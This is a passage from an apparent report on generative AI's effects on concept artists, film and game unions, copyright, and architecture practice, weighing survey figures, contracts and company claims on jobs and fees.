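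The data rules affect freelancers directly. An artist working from home on a Netflix series needs a tool that neither keeps the pictures nor trains on them, which may mean paying for a business account or running a model on their own computer. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* describes the principles as mainly about legal risk and the security of Netflix's intellectual property. That would explain why they are more precise about data than about jobs.

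Netflix calls generative AI tools "valuable creative aids" in a passage quoted in StreamTV Insider's *Netflix publishes partner guidelines for GenAI use in content production*. Mark Lezama, a copyright litigator at the law firm Knobbe Martens, thinks Netflix's guidance for partners can reduce the company's risk, but that its success depends on whether they comply.

### The time saved on *El Eternauta*

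A month before the guidance appeared, Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos told investors that generative AI had helped to show a building collapsing in Buenos Aires in *El Eternauta*, an Argentine science fiction series. He said the team had finished the sequence ten times faster than it could have with traditional visual effects tools, and that the show could not have afforded to make it that way.

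Like the savings in the AIdeation trial, the tenfold saving Sarandos described depends on an estimate of how long the usual method would have taken. He didn't give the number of artists or the hours they worked. The reduction in calendar days could come from fewer hours of work, more people working at once, or not counting the time spent setting up the tools.

If the collapse would have taken 5% of the series' visual effects work (a hypothetical figure), finishing it ten times faster would save only 4.5% of the total effects work. The claim is also about production art, so it doesn't show how long designers spent deciding what the ruined street should look like.

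His remark about cost makes the effect on jobs harder to judge. Broadcast describes the series as a case of AI cutting visual effects costs. But if the production could not have afforded the sequence any other way, the cheaper method added a scene without taking work from artists. The risk to them is that the producer of the next series may set a smaller effects budget because of this one.

### Ubisoft and Motherbrain

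On 19 November 2026 the French publisher Ubisoft announced Motherbrain, a subsidiary for generative AI, and confirmed 166 layoffs in Montréal and Québec. In *Ubisoft forms dedicated generative AI subsidiary Motherbrain*, Kerr (2026) mentioned the new company and the loss of 5,200 employees in four years in the same headline, but did not say whether the two were related.

Readers can check the total against the sources for the table's figures. The first two figures come from Insider Gaming, the third from its article *Ubisoft Has Reduced Its Headcount By Over 1,000 Employees*, and the last from Gamereactor's *Ubisoft founds Motherbrain, a studio dedicated to generative AI in games* (2026).

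| Date | Employees | Change since previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | 20,729 | |
| September 2025 | 17,097 | −3,632 |
| March 2026 | 16,590 | −507 |
| September 2026 | about 15,500 | about −1,090 |

More than two-thirds of the fall came before October 2025. The 166 people laid off in November aren't included, because the count stops in September. The 5,200 is not a count of layoffs, since a fall in headcount can also include people who left and weren't replaced.

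Ubisoft's troubles began before image generators were much use to a studio. It cancelled three unannounced games in January 2023, after cancelling four in July 2022, the month before Stable Diffusion's public release. It also wrote down the value of its development work by about €500 million and blamed a difficult market (Ubisoft, 2023). One early round of 124 layoffs fell mostly on business administration and IT, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ubisoft lays off a further 124 employees*.

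The faster losses of 2026 followed a large restructuring. In January, Ubisoft (2026) announced that it had cancelled six more games, delayed others and closed studios in Halifax and Stockholm. It planned to cut yearly fixed costs from €1.75 billion in 2022–23 to about €1.25 billion by March 2028. Management cited rising development costs and a market in which fewer big-budget games succeed. Gamereactor's *Black Flag Resynced beat Ubisoft's expectations, and 166 people were laid off* (2026) reports that Ubisoft made a net loss of €254.5 million in the half-year to September and that net bookings, its measure of sales, fell 16.5%.

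The work of Ubisoft's subsidiary Motherbrain has little to do with concept art. Ubisoft created it in November from the team behind *Teammates*, an experimental shooter in which players give spoken orders to AI companions. Ubisoft wants it to develop characters with memory and AI "game masters" that manage large game worlds. These tools seem more likely to affect writers and voice actors than environment designers. The subsidiary's creation also can't explain jobs that disappeared in the four years before it.

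AI may still have affected Ubisoft's artists. PC Gamer reported that chief executive Yves Guillemot has called AI "as big a revolution for our industry as the shift to 3D". In November 2025 players noticed an AI-generated picture on a loading screen in Ubisoft's *Anno 117*. The company said it was a placeholder that had slipped through review, and that its artists used AI tools for iteration, prototyping and exploration. Those uses could reduce orders for early concept art, which wouldn't be visible in a company-wide headcount.

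The number of concept artists per game would be more informative. If a publisher employs 200 of them on 20 games, cancels five games and keeps 150 artists, each remaining game still has ten on average, and the cancellations can account for the job losses. If it keeps only 100, the average falls below seven, and image generators would be one possible reason. The comparison would also have to include spending on freelancers and outsourcing firms.

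### The 2024 IATSE contract

Film artists in the United States have a union contract that covers AI. The International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) represents film crews, and its local unions include the Art Directors Guild and the Animation Guild. In 2024 it negotiated new contracts with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers, which bargains for the studios. The AI terms took up about six pages, and TheWrap's *These IATSE Artists Are Voting ‘No’ on Their Next Contract* quotes the most disputed ones.

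One clause keeps employees under the contract's terms when a producer assigns them to use an AI system, including when they write prompts. Another provides for consultation over a decision to use AI, but only if the employee asks for it and the production has time, and the employee can't veto the decision. A third forbids a producer to have an employee write prompts in a way that results in "the displacement of any covered employee". The contract also sets up training in AI tools.

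The clause on prompting protects employees whom a producer assigns to use AI, but it doesn't explicitly reserve that work for employees. A producer could read it as allowing anyone else, including the producer, to generate the designs.

According to a union insider, IATSE takes "employee" to mean a member of the local union that has jurisdiction over the work. Under this reading, only a member of the Art Directors Guild could use a studio's AI system for concept design on a covered production. IATSE relies on statements both sides made on the record during bargaining, which unions can use as evidence in a contract dispute. Phil Saunders, a concept designer who worked on Iron Man's suits, was unconvinced. He told TheWrap that "if it's not in the language, it doesn't exist", and he expected producers to design a film themselves before hiring an art department. Two years later, the guild made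 a similar complaint about Scorsese.

### Why some artists voted no

Saunders also thought nobody could enforce the ban on displacement, because the guild has no minimum staffing rules. He imagined a job that would have occupied ten illustrators for three months and now takes two illustrators three weeks. That would cut the work by 95%, from about 130 artist-weeks to six. Yet the studio wouldn't have dismissed anybody, because it would never have hired the other eight.

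The artists who opposed the deal often compared it with the contract the Writers Guild of America won after its 2023 strike. Under that contract, a studio can't force writers to use AI and must tell them when material it gives them is AI-generated. A similar disclosure rule for art departments would help with the problem Canavan described, since the artist would at least know that software may have chosen the position of the lighthouse.

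Zach Berger, lead creature designer on *Avatar: The Way of Water*, helped draft AI proposals for the Art Directors Guild but found none of them in the agreement. Members of the guild's Set Designers Council recommended voting against it, in a memo that IATSE said the guild had not authorised. Eight council members from the guild's illustrators and matte artists also recommended a no vote.

Saunders rejected the training programmes too. He said earlier software had taken real effort to learn and had added to his skills, whereas his 11-year-old could write a prompt as well as he could. The prompting experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues gives his view some support, though it didn't cover tools that edit part of a picture or follow a 3D block-out.

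The union had a reasonable case for the deal. When computer effects arrived, studios built up a largely non-union workforce to make them, and those artists have only recently begun to organise. Union insiders told TheWrap that bringing AI work under the contract would prevent this from happening again. A right to refuse AI work could have encouraged studios to send it to people outside the union. The agreement also raised pay and improved safety on set, so members who voted yes didn't necessarily endorse the AI terms.

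Storyboard artist Chris Brandt expected the contract to pass by a wide margin, but he saw no future for himself in the industry if it did. About 86% of voting members approved the main Hollywood agreement.

Many of the artists the union contract covers would call themselves freelancers, because studios hire them film by film. The contract protects them while they are on a covered production's payroll. It does not protect artists at non-union effects companies or at outsourcing firms abroad, even if they work on the same film.

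### The Animation Guild and the 2027 negotiations

The Animation Guild set up an AI task force in April 2023 to identify members' concerns, study the technology and recommend a response. The contract its members ratified in December 2024 contains terms on notice and consultation over generative AI, but gives artists no right to refuse it. Three members of the guild's negotiating committee, including the film director Mike Rianda, publicly opposed the deal because they thought its AI protections were too weak, but about three-quarters of voters approved it. The contract covers only studios that have signed it, so it doesn't protect artists at the overseas companies that do animation work for many American productions.

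Both contracts run until the end of July 2027. The artists who voted no have said they mainly want the next contracts to include a right to refuse and rules against replacing a crew with a smaller one.

Hannan's article for Duke University proposes that IATSE make using AI as expensive for a studio as not using it, much as the actors' union has tried to penalise the use of synthetic performers. This could protect IATSE's health and pension plans. Matthew Cunningham, an industrial designer who works on films, told TheWrap that fewer working members would mean lower contributions to both.

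The price is hard to set. If an illustrator in Saunders's example costs the studio $4,000 a week, the conventional job would cost $520,000 and the AI-assisted one $24,000, so the studio would owe the $496,000 difference. But the studio could argue that the conventional job would have needed only four illustrators, and nobody could check, just as nobody can check how long the collapsing building in *El Eternauta* would have taken without AI. A fixed fee for each production that uses image generators would be easier to collect, though it would bear little relation to the work lost.

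### Organising in games

Most game artists have no union contract. American game workers have begun to organise through the Communications Workers of America (CWA), and some of their agreements deal with AI. In December 2023 about 300 quality assurance workers at ZeniMax, a group of Microsoft studios, got the company to agree to notify their union when AI might affect their work and to bargain over it on request. The agreement did not cover concept artists. Artists were among the 241 developers who formed a union in 2024 at Bethesda Game Studios, which is also part of ZeniMax.

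Freelancers have a harder time getting a union contract, because US labour law gives the right to bargain collectively to employees but not to independent contractors. In 2025 the CWA launched United Videogame Workers, which anyone in the US or Canadian industry can join directly, including freelancers and people who have lost their jobs. The union can campaign and support members, but joining it doesn't give an artist a contract that binds an employer.

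Unionized staff artists can still lose their jobs when a studio closes. Workers at Ubisoft's Halifax studio joined CWA Canada in December 2025, and Ubisoft closed the studio weeks later. The company said the closure was part of its cost-cutting and unrelated to the union. Ubisoft was also closing other studios, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the union was a factor.

The best-known labour dispute over AI in games was the strike by voice and motion-capture performers that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA began in 2024. The settlement requires consent and payment for digital replicas. Consent is fairly simple to define for actors because a voice or movement can be recognised as one person's. It is harder to define for concept artists, because many people alter their work and a generator can learn from it without producing an identifiable copy.

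### Why copyright favours human artists

Copyright gives studios a commercial reason to keep people involved. US copyright protects only works with a human author, a rule that a federal appeals court confirmed in March 2025 in a case brought by the computer scientist Stephen Thaler. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't give users enough control to count as authors of the resulting picture. Users can still hold copyright in the human-made parts of a work, such as their own drawing where it is visible in the output, changes they make to the output, or a creative arrangement of generated pieces.

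Two decisions show which parts of AI-assisted work the Copyright Office has protected. In 2023 it protected the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not the individual pictures, which its author had made in Midjourney. In 2025 it registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, an image whose maker had repeatedly used inpainting to select and combine generated parts. The protection covered the selection and arrangement but not the individual parts.

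Suppose a studio generates the harbour town from a prompt and puts the picture in its game unchanged. A competitor could probably copy that picture without infringing US copyright. If an environment designer had redrawn the stilts and walkways, the studio could claim copyright in what the designer added. That protection could be worth a great deal for a character that will appear on toys and lunchboxes for 20 years, but it is worth almost nothing for a mood image that the studio discards after a meeting.

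Copyright therefore protects artists' jobs unevenly, because it gives a studio more reason to use people for finished designs than for exploring early ideas. Netflix's guidance makes a similar division. Copyright also doesn't require a large team, since one artist painting over generated images may contribute enough to protect parts of a design that ten artists might once have explored. A studio could also skip concept art and have a 3D artist build from a generated picture, and the law would then protect the 3D artist's own creative choices.

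Human-authorship rules also vary by country. Since 1988, British law has given copyright in computer-generated works without a human author to the person who made the arrangements necessary to create them. The government proposed abolishing this provision in a consultation that opened in December 2024.

Freelancers carry some of the risk because their contracts commonly require them to guarantee that the work is original and that they can transfer the rights. An artist who delivers a lightly edited Midjourney picture under such a contract may have sold rights that don't exist. An artist who works closely from a client's generated reference could innocently do the same, so it is safer to keep that reference and get the client's instructions in writing.

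### Disputes over training data

Artists also dispute whether companies had the right to train generators on their pictures. In January 2023 three artists, including the concept artist Karla Ortiz, who later opposed the IATSE contract, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that their main copyright claims were plausible enough to proceed, which is a much lower standard than proof that the companies broke the law.

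Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery did the same in September. They objected to the use of their films in training and to outputs that show recognisable characters. In Britain, Getty Images lost most of its case against Stability AI in November 2025. The High Court held that the model was not an infringing copy, because it didn't store Getty's photographs. Getty had dropped its claim about the training, which had taken place outside the country, so the court did not decide whether the training infringed copyright.

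A victory for the studios wouldn't necessarily help concept artists. American studios usually own the copyright in character art their employees make for films, and contracts with freelancers often give studios the copyright too. Damages for misuse of that art would go to the studio, which could then license its archive to an AI company or train its own generator on it. Independent illustrators who kept their rights have more to gain, although they generally have to register American works before they can sue for infringement.

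A studio could remove much of the legal uncertainty by training a generator only on pictures it owns, as Larian intends to do for any AI-generated assets in its finished games. Artists could still object that the studio might use years of their paintings to train a tool that reduces its need for new ones.

### What Steam requires games to disclose

Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, has required developers to disclose generative AI since January 2024. Its owner, Valve, distinguishes content that developers generate before release from content that a game generates during play, and shows much of the disclosure on the game's store page. In January 2026 Valve clarified that it wants developers to disclose content that players see or hear, including marketing material, but not software that merely makes development more efficient.

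Concept art therefore mostly falls outside the rule. A studio can generate a hundred images of a harbour, choose one and have its 3D artists build it by hand without disclosing any of this on the store page. If one of those images becomes a loading screen, the studio has to disclose it. Players who use the label to avoid games whose studios replaced concept artists with AI will fail to spot most of them. Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which runs a competing shop, also opposes such labels, arguing that they make no sense in game shops because nearly all future games will involve AI.

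Some awards apply stricter rules. In December 2025 the Indie Game Awards withdrew two prizes from *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33* because its makers had used generative AI during development. The game shipped with a few AI-generated placeholder textures, which the studio replaced within days. Hannan argues that film awards bodies should also spell out which uses of AI they allow.

The developer declares the use of generative AI to Steam, even when an outside company supplied the art. If a small studio buys textures from a contractor that subcontracts some of the work, it can only declare what those firms tell it.

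## Architecture: surveys, trials and reports from practice

An architect's picture represents a building that people will construct and then use for decades, so the architect has to work out how its parts join. A film crew only has to build the side of a house that the camera sees, and a game's environment artist can hide an awkward joint behind a barrel.

Someone also has to take responsibility for the result. In the United States, a licensed architect generally has to seal the drawings for buildings larger than a house. British law restricts who can use the title "architect" but allows other people to design buildings. In both countries, a client can sue over a negligent design.

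Architects usually charge by the project or project stage, whereas many film artists earn a day rate. In *ABI January 2026*, a monthly report by the American Institute of Architects, 73% of firm leaders said they regularly charged a fixed fee, 61% a professional fee plus expenses, and 24% a percentage of the construction cost. A practice that finishes its drawings early may therefore still receive the full fee.

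### From a picture to a measured model

Suppose a developer has generated a picture of flats on a quay. The picture doesn't show how big the building is, because a building twice as large and twice as far away would look the same. The architect has to guess the scale from something familiar, such as a door, then draw a plan and a section to check whether the parts fit together.

In this invented example, the picture shows a stair of 12 steps inside one of the flats. If the floors are 3.6 metres apart, each step is 300 mm high. Official guidance for England allows at most 220 mm on a private stair, so the stair needs 17 steps. With treads 240 mm deep, the five extra steps make it 1.2 metres longer, and a room has to be made smaller to fit it. The architect still has to work out the structure, pipes and escape routes, any of which may change the view the developer liked.

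An architect can avoid much of this by making the measured model first, then using a generator that follows its geometry to add only materials, light and people. The stair already has 17 steps in the model, but the architect still has to check that the generator hasn't redrawn it. Whether practices start from the picture or the model probably matters more to their work than whether they use AI at all, but most surveys cover only AI use.

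### How many practices use AI

In three surveys by the Royal Institute of British Architects (RIBA), the share of practices using AI rose from 41% in 2024 to 59% in 2025 and 74% in 2026. RIBA's announcement, reproduced in CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026), says the 2025 and 2026 figures cover practices that use AI for most projects, but *RIBA AI Report 2026 charts the growing role of artificial intelligence*, by the lawyers Croft and Benz (2026), says they cover practices that use it at least occasionally. The lawyers' version is more plausible, because most of the 41% in 2024 used AI only on some or occasional projects, as InsideHook's *A New Study Reveals AI's Inroads in Architecture* reported.

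In 2026, 56% of AI users, or about 41% of all practices, used the technology for early-stage visualisation. SAO Architects' *Architects Now Use AI Renders. Here's Why It's a Problem* (2026) cites a similar figure from the rendering-software company Chaos, which found that 44% of architects used AI for concept images. For work other than making images, 40% of AI users used it to check designs against standards and regulations, 32% to manage the practice and 24% for specifications or technical design.

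RIBA's announcement of its latest survey gives no sample size. More than 500 members answered the first survey (RIBA, 2024). Other professional bodies passed on an open invitation to the latest one, including CIAT, the body for architectural technologists, in *RIBA AI Survey 2026* (2026). As in the surveys of artists, people with strong views about AI were probably more likely to respond.

The overall rate also depends on the mix of practices that answered. More than 90% of practices with at least 50 staff used AI, compared with 84% of medium-sized practices and 63% of smaller ones. The overall rate was 74%, so only about half of the answers came from smaller practices. If smaller practices made up four-fifths of the profession (a hypothetical share), weighting the answers to match would lower the rate to about 68%.

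Among architects who used AI, 73% reported higher productivity, but only 17% of respondents agreed that AI had made their designs better. The environment designers who tested AIdeation also credited AI more with speed than with better designs.

The AIA's detailed survey of AI use is now dated, as it took place in June and July 2024. Mentz and Russo (2024), in *The Architect's Journey to Specification*, report that the institute wrote to a random sample of 10,000 contacts. This is a better method than an open link, but only 541 people completed the survey, and 55% of them were over 50. Only 6% used AI regularly in their jobs, while another 53% had tried it. Half of those with any experience of AI, or about 30% of all respondents, had used an image generator. According to Russo, only 5% of respondents had used AI and then stopped.

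More recent surveys often come from companies with products to sell. Chaos' *AI in Architecture Report 2026* (2026) presents a survey of nearly 800 people, conducted with the architecture website Architizer in November 2025. About 70% worked in architecture and 25% in interior design. Dezeen's paid article *Chaos survey finds "AI is becoming an active collaborator" in architecture workplaces* reports that 64% had experimented with AI. As with other vendors' surveys, many respondents may already have been customers.

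Interior designers deserve closer study because Seamans ranked them first of all occupations for exposure to image generation. Houzz, a home-renovation website that also sells software to professionals, surveyed more than 600 American construction and design professionals. *Houzz Survey Finds AI Adoption Soars Among Pros* (Hardwood Floors, 2026) reports that 41% of businesses used AI for everyday tasks, up seven percentage points in a year. But that figure combines designers with builders, who may want AI more for estimates than for pictures.

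Houzz's estimate of the benefits is also hard to interpret. Building Design+Construction's *AI adoption charges ahead in AEC industry* reports that 52% of firms saved at least three hours a week, 18% saved eight or more, and the average gain was worth $134,000 a year. Eight hours a week is about 400 hours a year, so each hour would have to be worth $335 to reach that sum. Houzz presumably multiplied the hours by the number of staff. If so, the estimate depends on everyone at a firm saving as much time as the person who answered the survey.

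### Trials with architecture students

Experiments could show whether image generators improve architects' early designs, but much of the recent research uses students. *Gen-AI-tecture* (2026) reviews several examples, including a 2023 experiment by Sadek and Mohamed in which students using image generators produced more innovative concepts than students using traditional methods. Choo, Park and Hong (2025) analysed two years of courses that used Stable Diffusion. At first students used it only to make pictures, but it became central to their design process as they combined it with Photoshop and with modelling programs such as Rhino and Revit.

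*Development and applications of Generative AI in architectural design studios* (2026) covers three semesters of teaching. The researchers interviewed participants and sorted their descriptions into four stages: research, concept design, development and finalisation. In the third semester, students designed future buildings for Kemeraltı, a historic quarter of İzmir, Turkey. Some included early generated pictures in their final presentation to show how the design had developed.

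Sorting the interviews by stage is a good idea, because a generator can help arrange rough volumes on a site but be of little use for the window details. Still, a student project has no builder and usually no paying client, so a tutor can reward an original scheme that would be too expensive to build. Xia and colleagues found a similar conflict between originality and feasibility in their toy experiment.

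To measure how generative AI affects a practice, researchers would have to give working architects the same site and brief, with and without the tool, and time them until they had a measured plan that met the regulations. Timing them only to the first attractive picture would leave out the work of correcting errors, such as a stair with the wrong number of steps.

### How practices describe their own use

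The architecture magazine Dezeen approached 53 leading studios, and 26 answered. *Big-name studios encouraging architects to use AI* reports that 25 of them used AI and encouraged staff to use it, and that 16 of those 25 used it to generate images. Because 27 studios didn't answer, the share of all 53 that generate images could be anywhere from 30%, if none of those 27 do, to 81%, if they all do.

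White Arkitekter, a Swedish practice, uses generative AI in early design to show ideas to clients and test several alternatives. Peter Leuchovius, who heads its digital office, told Dezeen that this lets clients take a more active part in the design. The American practice HOK also uses AI to try more versions in the concept phase. Tiffany Dahlen of the Chinese studio MAD said AI sometimes found connections she hadn't thought of, but at other times was "just repetitive, inaccurate or not creative enough".

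Zaha Hadid Architects, known for complex curved buildings, adopted the tools early. By 2024, Patrik Schumacher, who leads the firm, had said it used AI on a significant share of its projects, InsideHook reported. Two of its directors told Dezeen that they gave teams clear guidance on handling data and room to experiment. Neither they nor Leuchovius described who selected the generated images or how anyone turned a chosen image into a measured model.

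Surveys that record only whether a practice uses AI for early-stage visualisation leave a serious gap in the evidence, because they don't show how much repair work the generated images create. If a partner picks one of 50 generated facades and hands it to an assistant, the assistant has to work out where the floors go, much as 3D artists in games have to rebuild generated concepts. If the assistant has already modelled the floors and the partner generates only the cladding, there is far less to repair.

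Tim Fu, who runs a small London studio, told RIBA Journal that a rendering company might take a few weeks to build its models and finish the pictures after several rounds of comments. By generating the pictures in-house, the studio can see results "almost in real-time" and make design decisions as it goes, which Fu says helps it compete with larger firms. Chan (2026), in *AI and the changing role of the architect*, also describes AI as changing how a practice generates and communicates ideas, without replacing architectural thinking. These are the practices' own accounts, and architects have good reason to present themselves as up to date in public.

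### Visualisers

Architecture practices have typically outsourced their renderings to visualisation studios, but they increasingly make them in-house at a fraction of the time and cost, Dezeen reports. Fu called outside renderers "the middlemen in the design communication process". Xavier De Kestelier, head of design at the practice Hassell, said that people without specialist rendering skills can now produce "highly sophisticated, high-end visualisations". The Danish practice CF Møller estimated that generative AI had cut its use of Photoshop by 80%.

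SAO Architects compare a $3,000 studio rendering with a Midjourney subscription at $10 a month. But visualisers do some work that a cheap picture doesn't replace. When they build a 3D model from an architect's plans, they may notice that a window cuts through a beam, whereas a generator working from a rough view could paint over the clash. Some British planning applications also need verified views, for which a surveyor records the camera's position and a visualiser fits an accurate model into the photograph. Such a view would be worthless if a generator moved the roofline by a metre.

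Visualisers who have lost work are hard to count. US occupational statistics don't give them a separate category, and when a practice stops buying renderings, there is no dismissal to count. On Upwork, 3D modelling and computer-aided design kept a steady share of job posts in the year to mid-2026, but that category includes products and machine parts as well as buildings.

*The future of the architecture visualisation industry in the age of AI*, by the recruitment company Architecture Social, argues that visualisers will have to help studios make better decisions, not only produce images. It favours candidates who combine AI with programs such as Revit and Unreal. The advice is sensible for an individual, but it doesn't show how many such jobs exist. If three visualisers learn to advise on design and their practice needs only one adviser, the other two will still have to look for work elsewhere.

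### Staff numbers and junior architects

In RIBA's 2026 survey, 59% of practices thought AI would lead to staff reductions across the profession, but RIBA has found no clear evidence of sector-wide cuts so far. In an earlier RIBA survey cited by RIBA Journal, 46% expected AI to harm employment and 22% expected it to help.

In May 2026, the AIA asked leaders of American firms whether AI had affected their staffing over the past year. In *ABI May 2026* (2026), 88% said it had no impact, 3% had cut staff because of AI, 2% had hired because of it and 7% gave another answer. These are shares of firms, not jobs, so a practice that hires ten people counts the same as one that dismisses a single person. The respondents are owners, principals and partners who volunteer for a monthly panel. They know whom they dismissed, but they answered only for their own staff, so the figures leave out the visualisers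 they used to commission.

Architecture firms had more obvious reasons than AI to dismiss people in 2026. The AIA's billings index was 44.5 in May, and a score below 50 means more firms saw billings fall than rise. The institute blamed inflation and the conflict in Iran, which had led clients to pause projects. US architectural services employed 1,100 fewer people in May than in February, according to the AIA's *ABI June 2026* (2026).

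Even so, 23% of leaders in the May survey said they were short of architecture staff, by an average of four posts, and 15% said they had too many, by an average of five. That makes about 92 unfilled posts and 75 surplus staff for every 100 firms. A practice that can't find four architects may use AI to get through the work and then stop looking. Those four posts would never be filled, but its leader could truthfully report that nobody had lost a job, and might well answer that AI had no impact.

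Those four posts might have gone to beginners. In RIBA's 2026 survey, 61% agreed that AI would make it harder for people early in their careers to gain essential skills, because it automates the routine tasks they learn from. Someone who has drawn 20 stairs will quickly see that 12 steps are too few. A beginner who only chooses between finished pictures may not learn to notice such mistakes, even after becoming a senior architect. Aspiring architects in the US also face a formal obstacle that concept artists do not, because they must log several thousand hours of practical experience before they can get a licence.

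Younger architects weren't clearly the most worried, at least in 2024. Mentz and Russo found that 31% of those under 35 were very concerned about job displacement, compared with 42% of those aged 35 to 50. But only about 65 respondents were under 35, so the 31% figure could easily be off by 11 points.

### Clients who bring generated pictures

SAO Architects describe a developer's AI-generated images of homes with ceilings and layouts that nobody could build. The kitchen layout would have broken every building code the writer knew of, but the developer "didn't see the problem". This is a single anecdote from the firm's own website, and SAO admit to a commercial worry about such images. Still, their complaint is easier to check than Canavan's about generated references for games, because an inspector can measure a kitchen against a building code.

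The consequences also reach buyers who never met the architect. SAO worry most about generated images in sales material. Unlike a film audience, buyers expect to live in the place they are shown. Someone may put down a deposit on a flat because the images show tall windows, and later learn that the real ones stop at shoulder height.

It isn't clear how often clients arrive with generated designs. Houzz also surveyed nearly 3,200 American homeowners who were renovating, and Hardwood Floors reports that 22% had experimented with AI during the project. Some may only have asked a chatbot about prices. In the AIA's 2024 survey, only about a tenth of the firms that used or were considering AI gave demand from clients or partners as a reason, while about three-quarters wanted to save time or money. That question was about clients who want their architect to use AI, not clients who use it themselves.

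Generated pictures can help clients too, since many people can't read a plan. At White Arkitekter the client looks at alternatives with the design team, so an architect can point out straight away that one won't fit the site. The developer in SAO's account had settled on the pictures before an architect could object.

### Who should answer for the design

In RIBA's survey, 55% of respondents believed that AI would enable people without sufficient qualifications to design buildings. Unqualified people can already legally design buildings in Britain, as long as they don't call themselves architects, so AI would mainly make their proposals look more professional. RIBA campaigns for rules that would require people who make critical decisions about a building to have the right skills, and the architects it represents would gain from such rules.

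Taylor (2026), an architect, calls this defensive reaction "absolutely the wrong response" in *If AI can do most of what we think an architect does*. Taylor argues that the profession has confused making drawings and images with architectural intelligence. If architects could offer only pictures and options, their claim to be valuable would be weak.

RIBA and Taylor disagree less than they seem to. RIBA's case is persuasive for fire escapes and structure, where a mistake can kill people who didn't choose the designer. Taylor's argument doesn't establish that an unqualified person should be free to design a residential tower's escape routes. It does apply to a homeowner generating 30 kitchen designs, and RIBA's case would be a poor reason to stop that.

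Croft and Benz stress that, for now, the architect remains responsible whatever software was involved. Architects told RIBA they were unsure whether their professional indemnity insurance would cover errors made by AI and worried about higher premiums. Only 19% of practices had a written AI policy, although 56% of larger ones did. Croft and Benz recommend that practices deal with AI in their contracts with clients and subconsultants, so a visualiser may have to agree not to use a tool that the practice itself uses every day.

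The risk of using AI depends heavily on the task. A misleading mood image may waste a meeting, but the architect can correct it at the next stage. If an architect relies on AI to check the fire regulations and it misses something, the mistake may be built before anybody finds it. Checking the output properly takes time, which reduces the productivity gain.

### Where the saved time goes

When a design takes less time, the way a practice charges determines who benefits first. In an invented example that leaves out software and overheads, a concept stage needs 200 hours of staff time at a cost of £50 an hour, and the client pays £16,000, or £80 an hour. A generator then cuts the work to 160 hours.

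| What happens | Client pays | Staff cost | Practice keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the generator | £16,000 | £10,000 | £6,000 |
| Fixed fee, staff move to other paid work | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Fixed fee, staff draw more options | £16,000 | £10,000 | £6,000 |
| Hourly fee | £12,800 | £8,000 | £4,800 |
| Fixed fee, client negotiates 20% off | £12,800 | £8,000 | £4,800 |

A practice that charges by the hour loses money by working faster unless it fills the time with other work or raises its rate, in this case to £87.50. A practice on a fixed fee can keep the saving until the client learns how quickly it now produces the pictures. A fee based on construction cost works in much the same way, because designing a building faster doesn't change what it costs to build.

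Practices report results that could fit several rows of the table. White Arkitekter and HOK describe making more alternatives. In RIBA's survey, 57% of those who had assessed their return on AI investment reported a positive one, which suggests higher margins at some practices, though they made the assessment themselves. In January 2026, 56% of American firm leaders told AIA that negotiating fees was harder than two years earlier, but AIA's report doesn't mention AI, and clients can bargain hard in any slump.

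The accounts of British practices are also hard to interpret. Specification Online's *UK architecture shows renewed strength with overall rises in revenue and profits* (2025) reports that revenue at RIBA's chartered practices rose 24% in a year to £5 billion, and that profits rose too. RIBA attributed this to international work, and practices with at least 100 staff earned 83% of the overseas revenue. Large practices are also the heaviest users of AI, so readers could easily mistake profits from overseas projects for profits from faster rendering.
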